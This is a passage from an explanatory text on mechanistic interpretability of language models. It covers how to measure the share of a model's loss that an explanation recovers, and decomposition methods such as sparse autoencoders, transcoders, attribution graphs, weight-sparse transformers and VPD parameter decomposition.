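3. Replace the output of every other part with its output on an unrelated text.
4. Measure the loss, and repeat with many texts.

If the loss stays the same, the explanation has passed the test. If the loss rises, some output carried information that the explanation left out. For example, the previous-token head might also record whether "D" began a name.

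The researchers usually report the result as a percentage of the loss recovered. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* warns that this number can fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. It exceeds 100% if scrubbing removes something that was making the predictions worse, and is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline. In a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the main claims of one explanation recovered 88% to 93% of the loss.

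The hypothesis that every part depends on the entire text would score 100%, because the only permitted replacement is the original output, but it explains nothing. Hypotheses should therefore be judged on how specific they are as well as on their score. A wrong hypothesis can also score 100%, because the loss is an average and better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others. Comparing the scrubbed and original probabilities token by token would reveal this.

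### Circuits that share parts

So far we have added up mechanisms for the same predictions. Another approach is to trace a circuit for each of many tasks and see how much of the model the circuits cover together. This works only if the circuits are reasonably distinct. Li and Subramani tested whether they are in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions.

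For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and MLP layers as the parts and once with single MLP neurons, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Then they removed each circuit and measured accuracy on its own task and on the others.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
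|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% / 78% | 4% / 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

In each cell, the first figure is for EAP-IG and the second for RelP. The more specific neuron circuits are also much less stable, since few neurons recur across examples. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave results similar to those for neurons.

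The team measured overlap by dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Under EAP-IG, circuits of heads and layers for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 parts each share about 72 parts and cover about 128 in total, so adding their sizes to get 200 would overstate their coverage by more than half. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers.

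Two tasks can share a part without sharing a mechanism, since one MLP layer can store facts for one task and do arithmetic for another. The parts that belonged to only one of two circuits were mostly not specific to that circuit's task either. Addition was the exception, since removing the parts exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

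The choice of scoring method made an even larger difference. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG. A list of circuits made with one method is weak evidence about how a model divides its computation, and the size of a circuit does not indicate how much of the loss it explains.

### Loss recovered and pretraining compute recovered

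The joint test gives the loss of a replacement model, and most papers convert it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − replacement's loss) / (baseline loss − full model's loss)

Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a loss of 2.71 nats. A uniform guess scores 10.83. If the replacement model scores 3.5, then

loss recovered = (10.83 − 3.5) / (10.83 − 2.71) = 7.33 / 8.12 ≈ 90%

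This explanation is less complete than it sounds. The full model's perplexity is 15, while the replacement's is 33. On average (geometric mean), the replacement gives the right token less than half the probability that the full model does.

The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. The table keeps the replacement's loss at 3.5 and the full model's at 2.71. The losses for the zeroed model and the two frequency tables are assumptions.

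| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Model with its internal vectors set to zero | 13.0 | 92% |
| Uniform guess | 10.83 | 90% |
| Token frequencies | 7.5 | 84% |
| Bigram frequencies | 5.5 | 72% |

Using a broken model as the baseline makes results look better, because a broken model can be confidently wrong and so do worse than a uniform guess. In the discussion thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq complains that papers on sparse autoencoders often report loss recovered without giving the baseline or the original model's loss, so readers can't tell how good the result is. He adds that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Models learn common patterns after little training, and each later reduction in loss takes far more.

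Pretraining compute recovered takes this into account:

pretraining compute recovered = compute used when the original model first reached the replacement's loss / compute used in its whole training

The example above uses figures from a real model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and then decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so a replacement with a loss of 3.5 would recover less than 8% of the compute, even though it explains 90% of the loss. The compute measure becomes very sensitive near the end of training. The model reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training, so a replacement only 0.01 nats worse than the fully trained model would score 82%.

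Neither number is the true share of the model explained. Compute recovered depends on how efficiently the original model was trained, so Bushnaq and colleagues caution against comparing models trained with different efficiency. If a training run uses much of its compute for little gain, even a good replacement scores badly. The measure also requires a record of the loss during training. Without one, researchers can estimate how much compute a new model would need to reach the replacement's loss, but someone replying in the thread notes that the right scaling curve is hard to find. A replacement with the same loss as an early checkpoint can also make different predictions. For example, it might predict rare facts correctly that the checkpoint had not yet learned, but get common grammar wrong.

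### Percentages and precision

In the blog post *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that a neural network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". His main example is a table of n-gram statistics for sequences of up to three or four tokens, which he says closes most of the gap in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. If closing a large percentage of that gap were enough to explain a model, we would have to conclude that n-grams largely explain Llama.

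Vaintrob gives no figures, but our example supports the point. A table with a loss of 4.5 nats would recover 78% of the loss, although, as he notes, n-gram tables do worse than even very small transformers. Most of the improvement over a uniform guess comes from knowing which tokens are common and which tend to follow each other, and what people value in a large model is part of the rest.

Requiring an explanation to account for all of the loss would also be a mistake, in his view, because models memorise individual passages as well, and no useful explanation would list every one. He proposes choosing a level of loss and testing the explanation on a version of the model degraded to that level. Researchers would make this version by sampling at random from weights that are near the trained ones and give the chosen loss. This should remove mechanisms that take a lot of information to store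 but lower the loss only a little, and leave the more general ones. The gap between the model's loss and that of a much stronger model could serve as a unit of precision.

One reader of the post objected that an ability may arrive abruptly as models grow, as in-context learning perhaps does. An explanation of such an ability would account for the most loss near one level of precision and less on either side, which would make loss a less natural scale. Another reader asked why anyone should build a degraded model when the aim is to explain the original. The same reader doubted that "the most general" version is well defined, since a model could keep a few very general mechanisms and some memorised text, or many mechanisms of intermediate generality. Vaintrob replied that degrading the model removes distractions, such as memorised details of the test sentences, so an explanation might account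 for *all* of the degraded model's loss. He conceded that most mechanisms would probably fade gradually, and that the gap between generations of models is much too fine a scale for most current experiments.

The post's warning is better supported than its remedy, which is only a set of suggested experiments. Using another measure of similarity wouldn't avoid the problem. A comment in Bushnaq's thread points out that the same difference in predicted probabilities probably reflects far more internal damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because a small fraction of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to make the most common predictions. Another comment recommends using the degraded model and looking for what it does worse.

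### Reporting an explained share

A reader can interpret a figure such as "90% explained" only if the researcher also reports the following.

1. The baseline. Give the losses of the baseline, the replacement and the full model in nats. Use an n-gram table from the same training text as a second, harder baseline, and add pretraining compute recovered if checkpoints exist.
2. The ablation. Say what replaced the parts outside the explanation, and repeat the measurement with at least one other replacement.
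3. The data. Use text that played no role in finding the mechanisms, and give separate losses for different kinds of text as well as the average.
4. The interactions. Compare the joint effect of the mechanisms with the sum of their separate effects, and test pairs that serve the same predictions. Include the parts that lower predictions.
5. The uncertainty. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole documents, since tokens in the same document aren't independent, and repeat the search for mechanisms with another scoring method.

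For the example above, with invented measurements, a report could read: "On 2,000 new documents, the replacement model had a loss of 3.50 nats (95% interval 3.46 to 3.54), compared with 2.71 for the full model, 10.83 for a uniform guess and 5.50 for a bigram table. It recovers 90% of the full model's improvement over the uniform guess and 72% of its improvement over the bigram table. Measured in pretraining compute, it recovers less than 8%. We replaced the outputs of all other parts with their averages. When we used outputs from random texts instead, the loss was 3.90. The mechanisms lowered the loss by a total of 8.1 nats when we tested them one at a time, but by 7.3 nats together, so they partly overlap."

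## Decomposing a whole model at once

Researchers can also break up the entire model first and then find out what the pieces do. This way, they don't have to guess which abilities the model has, and the pieces don't have to be heads or neurons, most of which have several roles. One approach rewrites the model's activations (its internal vectors) as combinations of simpler features. Another trains a new model with so few connections that people can understand its circuits. The most recent approach splits the weights of an existing model into simple pieces.

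### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each internal vector is a sum of a few features from a very long list of possible ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover this list. It learns a large number of directions dᵢ, usually many more than the vector x has dimensions, and computes how much of each is present:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

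reconstruction of x = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest amounts. Researchers hope that a person can name each feature, for example as "this text is in French".

A sparse autoencoder describes what the model has computed at some point, but not how. A transcoder also describes part of the computation. It uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

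A model loses much of its ability when parts of it are replaced in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This agreement rate doesn't measure how much of the loss the features account for.

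### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one prediction through the features of a transcoder. The researchers run the model on a prompt, note which features are active, and hold the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. The effect of one feature on a later one is then linear:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t on this prompt)

If feature s has an activation of 3 and the weight from s to t is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t's input. The researchers add the transcoder's errors as separate terms so the graph matches the original model on the prompt. Then they remove weak connections, name the remaining features and test the explanation by changing features in the original model.

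In a companion study, Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggests that the model identifies the state before its capital. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is based on their own judgement and on prompts they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain.

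A graph with fixed attention weights can show that the induction circuit predicting "urs" after "Mrs D" moves information about "urs" to the current position, but not why the head attended to "urs". This omission matters because finding the right position is most of what an induction head does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by interactions between features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, consider this progress, but say it usually doesn't lead to simple attention circuits because the computation is spread over many heads. They add that the connections between features are noisy when measured across all text, so researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time.

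Other groups can now make attribution graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe an open library that supports small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and another by the research group EleutherAI.

Marks and colleagues had already combined sparse autoencoder features with an automatic search for behaviours in 2024. They built on Michaud and colleagues' method of clustering predictions, which groups examples without anyone choosing a task. For each group, they estimated which features affect the prediction and how those features affect one another. This produced thousands of circuits automatically. It is close to what an explanation of next-token prediction needs, since the behaviours come from ordinary text. But the circuits can be very large. Gao and colleagues complain that explaining a behaviour this way takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The method also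 has the same weaknesses as the clusters it starts from.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues train models that are less tangled from the start, which avoids the problem of untangling an ordinary one. They train transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of entries they keep falls during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of those numbers.

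To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the stream. A switched-off node outputs its average value over the training text. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same pretraining loss.

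The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow in full.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to decide where to look, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the current position. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

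Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it does, as do dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. These tests support the explanation more strongly than the small size of the circuits does, because the mechanism predicted errors that the team had not used to find it.

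Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the extra compute and this size limit as unsolved problems.

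A readable model still has to be explained. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The string circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so the team thinks someone could find it by reading the weights alone. The main channels of the list circuit have 283 connections, and the team doubts that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

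In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of a sparse model can be understood without first choosing a task. They set single weights from the MLP layers to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in ordinary text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A rule passes if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of its effect on the loss in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose best rule reliably passed on new text.

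| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

In the two story models, which are the fairest comparison, sparsity raised the share of weights that passed the test about sixfold. Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights failed. For a weight with a rule describing when it matters, the researchers would still have to find out what it contributes.

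Sparse training produces a new model, so it doesn't directly explain one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to solve this problem with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. They trained them so that either model's activations could replace the other's at each layer. They then changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one, which sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. A similar change for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. Both were hand-picked cases in a four-layer model.

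Sparse models are also useful as test cases for other methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a five-layer model for this purpose, with a 256-dimensional stream, trained on simple children's stories.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights of an existing model, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

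W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it returns u_c (v_c · x), which is the direction u_c scaled by the dot product of x with v_c. The last term, Δ, is the part of the original matrix that the rank-one terms leave out. An MLP matrix between a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one term takes only 3,840 numbers to specify. A matrix can have more of these terms than it has rows or columns, so the method can find overlapping mechanisms, as the superposition hypothesis suggests they are.

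There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD looks for one in which each prediction needs very few of the pieces. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company behind most of the research, gives the example of weights that store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing those weights shouldn't harm the prediction on a prompt that doesn't need this fact.

A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates which ones each prediction needs. For every piece at every position in the text, it outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. To check these estimates, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

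m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, and the piece can be fully present, fully absent or anything in between. The importance of Δ is always zero. The masked model should make the same predictions as the original for *every* choice of r.

This test is much stricter than one that removes all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 4 to a logit and another subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both could count as unimportant under the looser test. Removing only one changes the logit by 4, so both are important under the stricter test.

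The stricter test also rules out a useless decomposition that would otherwise look perfect. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training text, choose it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and call every other piece unimportant there. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. If the other pieces can be restored in any combination, they interfere with the right one and spoil the predictions.

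Nobody can try every choice of r, so training uses random values and also an adversary, which adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the predictions as bad as it can. The full training loss is

0.5 · adversarial + 0.5 · random + 0.0002 · importance + 0.0001 · frequency + 10⁷ · leftover

1. The adversarial term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, with r chosen by the adversary.
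2. The random term is the same divergence with r drawn at random. It keeps the training from concentrating on worst cases at the expense of typical ones.
3. The importance term adds up gᵖ over all pieces and averages the total over positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 counts as 0.01 at the start and about 0.4 at the end, so the term comes closer and closer to counting the pieces in use.
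4. The frequency term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. If a piece has an importance of 1 at n positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, its contribution is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n). One piece that serves 1,000 positions costs about 9,970, while two pieces that serve 500 each cost about 8,970 together. The importance term is the same in both cases and so gives no reason to split the piece.
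5. The leftover term is the mean squared size of the entries in Δ. Its huge coefficient only compensates for how small these squares are, about 0.0000024 by the end of training.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that these are the best possible terms. They want a short description of the computation, and they minimise the number of simple pieces in use as a substitute for that. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

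### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. The method started with 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still live at the end, with an average importance above one millionth. On average, 205 of these live pieces, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at a given position.

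The table gives the loss for several ways of masking the pieces, all without Δ. The share of loss recovered uses the loss of a uniform guess, 10.83 nats, as its baseline.

| Version | Loss | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
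| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The replacement model in the last row recovers about 96% of the loss but only 8% of the pretraining compute. The figure of 205 pieces per position comes from the row above, where the loss is 2.94. By either measure, this is a good result for replacing every attention and MLP matrix in a model, but the pieces still don't capture what the original model learned in roughly the last nine-tenths of its training.

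The adversary degrades the model's predictions more. To evaluate the decomposition, the team started a new adversary, required it to use the same values of r on all 128 texts in a batch, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model is well calibrated, a uniform guess would have a divergence of about 8.1. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than a uniform guess, even though the adversary only changes pieces that are unimportant according to the decomposition.

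Bushnaq and colleagues argue that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake. A model in superposition has many idle mechanisms that each add a little noise, and the noise normally cancels. An adversary could stop it from cancelling by keeping the mechanisms that push one way and removing those that push the other, although nobody would do this when studying or editing the model. Making the adversary use the same values of r on many texts limits this but may not prevent it. The team doesn't know how robust a correct decomposition should be. Until someone settles this, 205 is better read as the number of pieces that usually suffice than as the number the model uses.

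Another concern is that nobody has explained how the importance network selects pieces. The network takes in the activations of every layer at every position, and the dimensions the team lists imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. An account of the form "these 205 pieces produced the prediction" doesn't explain how the network selected those pieces.

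### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers. Transcoders trained with their usual objective, which is to match each layer's output, raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts. That comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions. When the team trained transcoders to do the same, the best ones did better than VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained in.

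Those conditions concern whether a transcoder receives the vectors the original model would have computed or vectors that include errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. Single-layer transcoders trained on the original vectors raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on such vectors, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when the errors carried through. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both tests. The transcoders seem to have adapted to the exact conditions they trained in rather than simply learning what each MLP layer does.

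Transcoders also show feature splitting, in which a larger list of features replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. When the team increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller single-layer transcoder had more than one close match in the larger one. When they gave VPD eight times as many pieces, the figure was 2.7%, and the number of live pieces stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging for counting a model's mechanisms, since the count shouldn't depend on the number of pieces chosen in advance.

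The pieces are less stable across runs. When the team repeated VPD with different random starting points, the average piece's write direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.48 with its best match in another run, where 1 means an identical direction. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 for single layers and 0.61 across layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Even if so, a researcher can't assume that a piece found in one run would appear in another.

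VPD's clearest advantage is that it decomposes attention. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important at nearly every position, and both are spread over several heads. Together they make those heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Several heads share this behaviour, even though one of them looks like a textbook previous-token head, so a search that treats each head as a unit would divide one mechanism into several parts.

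### Closing a bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. To find the pieces behind this prediction, the team kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of importances with which the model still predicts ">" under random and adversarial masks, which left 158 pieces. They traced the main route by estimating how strongly each piece influences the next and by removing pieces from the original model.

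1. In the second layer, attention at "v" brings information from "<". Part of this is the general habit of attending to recent tokens, and part comes from a key piece that responds to punctuation and formatting. Removing the layer's attention output pieces at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015.
2. In the third layer, the query pieces respond partly to what the second layer delivered. They look for an opening delimiter, find "<", and bring over information about which kind of bracket it is. Removing this layer's attention output pieces lowers ">" to 0.02, while ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still expects a closing bracket but no longer knows which one.
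3. Two MLP pieces, one in the third layer and one in the fourth, turn this information into a higher logit for ">". Removing the first lowers the probability to 0.243, removing the second lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

We can use the last three figures to check whether the two MLP pieces are redundant, with each compensating when the other is removed. They look redundant only when measured by the loss, which rises by 0.81 and 1.24 nats when they are removed separately, or 2.05 in total, and by 2.48 when both are removed. The log-odds of ">", which behave more like logits, fall by 1.32 and 1.86 separately, or 3.19 when summed before rounding, and by 3.22 together, so the two effects almost exactly add up.

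The team then repeated the search using the importances as the masks, so that every unimportant piece was fully or largely absent and no adversary could bring it back. This gave a graph of only 14 pieces, which still predicts ">" under these masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. It looks like a much better explanation because a person can read it in a few minutes and recognise the main route.

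A direct test shows why the simpler masking misleads. When the team removed the second layer's attention output pieces from the original model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they deleted the same pieces from the 158-piece graph, adversarial masks gave a similar probability of 0.021, but the simpler masking gave almost 1, which would suggest that the layer is unnecessary. A probability near 1 is also suspicious because the intact model gives only 0.547. The simpler masking leaves out everything that favours other answers, so even a weak push towards ">" is enough to bring its probability close to 1.

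The same thing happened with "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces raise this to 0.895. Some carry the information that the subject is female, and others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005. The graph the team found with the adversary has 150 pieces and keeps the probability at 0.443, so it also leaves something out. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by learning a mask. A small circuit with a high score may show which parts are enough to produce an answer, but not which parts the model uses.

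### Editing one piece

If a piece does one job, changing it should affect only that job. The team tested this on text emoticons such as ":)" and ";)" by trying to make the model complete all of them as surprised faces, ":o". They had found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They needed this selectivity because most colons aren't part of emoticons, so they couldn't make "o" follow every colon.

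They edited one of the six. The piece reads a number along v and writes along u, so they kept v and replaced u:

new piece = −α (d / ‖d‖) vᵀ

where d is the unembedding column for "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this piece reads a negative number on emoticons, so the product raises the logit of "o". The edit needs no training and had the intended effect.

As a baseline, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to predict "o" in the same places and leave the surrounding predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general.

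| Baseline | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore edits the model more cleanly than the manual edit does. The manual edit is attractive when examples are scarce or when someone wants to know exactly what changed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so most other edits would probably be harder.

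### Factoring the weights

A newer method needs neither an importance network nor an adversary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A · B

Column i of A and row i of B together form a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but each piece reads from and writes to only a few numbers. This makes the connections sparse, as in Gao and colleagues' models. VPD's pieces can read from and write to every number, and are sparse in that each is needed for only a small share of inputs. The fit minimises the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations, which prioritises accuracy on the kinds of input the model receives in practice.

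On one MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small, the method came close to the original loss after a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for a transcoder. It also needed fewer connections to preserve the model's performance on four standard circuit tasks. Counting connections favours a method designed to have few of them, but the team reports that it generally needed fewer pieces too. VPD never got close enough to the original loss on this matrix for a fair comparison of circuits. A variant that matches the matrix's output instead of the model's predictions did better. Perhaps the team hadn't found the right settings for VPD, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that at least three of its settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model.

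When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values while leaving the zeros in place brought it down to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Because the fine-tuning optimised next-token prediction rather than agreement with the original weights, the loss of 3.44 is evidence that the sparse model predicts well, but not that it does so in the same way as GPT-2.

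Yan and colleagues have replaced a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. A version of the method needs only the weights and no text, so researchers could apply it to many training checkpoints to follow how circuits form.

### Choosing a route

Attribution graphs are the practical choice for explaining a single answer from a large model. Ready-made tools exist for several open models, and a graph can suggest intermediate steps that nobody thought to look for. Since the transcoder only approximates the original model, a researcher should confirm each important step by changing it in the original. Graphs for single prompts can't be added up to show how much of the model's loss has been explained.

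Weight-sparse models are useful for studying what a complete mechanism can look like. They are also good for practice, because a beginner can trace every weight in a circuit, such as the one for closing strings, and then try to predict the circuit's mistakes. How much we can learn from them about an existing model depends on whether that model uses the same mechanism. The shared failure on long lists suggests that it sometimes does.

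To explain a particular model's loss, researchers should start with its weights. VPD's pieces cover both attention and MLP layers and add up to the original matrices except for a small remainder, so researchers can directly measure the model's loss with any subset of them. VPD is currently practical for models with tens of millions of parameters. Factoring into sparse matrices takes less compute, which makes it better suited to larger models or a quick search, but it doesn't estimate which pieces a particular prediction needs. With either method, researchers should check small circuits by removing the same pieces from the original model, since the 14-piece bracket graph looked convincing until the team did this.

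## What a complete decomposition would have to cover

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition recovers about 97% of their model's loss with an average of 205 pieces per position. That percentage doesn't show what is missing or whether it matters. To judge completeness, it helps to split it into separate requirements and decide what result would satisfy each.

| Requirement | What would count as meeting it |
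|---|---|
| Every kind of prediction | The explanation gives the model's own probabilities on each kind of text, including where the model is wrong or unsure |
| Every weight matrix | The pieces add up to all the weights, and each piece has a known role |
| Interactions | The explanation predicts the effect of changing two parts together, inside a neuron or across positions |
| An account that runs | A program written from the explanation alone produces the predictions |
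| Local explanations that combine | Explanations of different predictions use the same parts in the same roles |
| Unfamiliar text | The explanation holds on kinds of text that played no part in finding it |
| Usable length | A person can find and check the relevant part in a reasonable time |

### Mistakes and confidence

Some explanations already predict a model's errors, such as "keep … in bay" or a long nested list mistaken for a flat one. A complete decomposition would also have to explain the model's confidence, which is easier to overlook. Because confident mistakes raise the loss so much, training favors parts that adjust confidence without changing which token ranks first.

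Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe two kinds of neuron in the last MLP layer that do this. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, yet direct logit attribution gives them almost no effect on any token. They work through normalisation instead. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, and its unembedding matrix U almost ignores about a dozen directions in that space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. If n is the neuron's output and x is the rest of the stream, n · U is close to zero, so

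logits = (x + n) · U / σ(x + n) ≈ x · U / σ(x + n)

where σ is the standard deviation by which the model divides the stream. The neuron's output drops out of the numerator but still increases the divisor, which shrinks all the logits together. Suppose the top token's logit is 4 higher than the next one's, which makes it 55 times as likely. If an entropy neuron raises the divisor by 25%, the gap falls to 3.2 and the top token is only about 25 times as likely. The ranking stays the same.

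To test this, the team replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text, once letting the divisor change and once holding it at its original value. The two versions changed the loss by similar amounts for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but by substantially different amounts for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect. The team found entropy neurons in five families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

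Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from unigram frequencies, which the model defaults to when its confidence is low. Token frequency neurons and entropy neurons both help limit the loss from confident wrong predictions. For example, when a text repeats an earlier phrase, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which reduces the loss if it stops.

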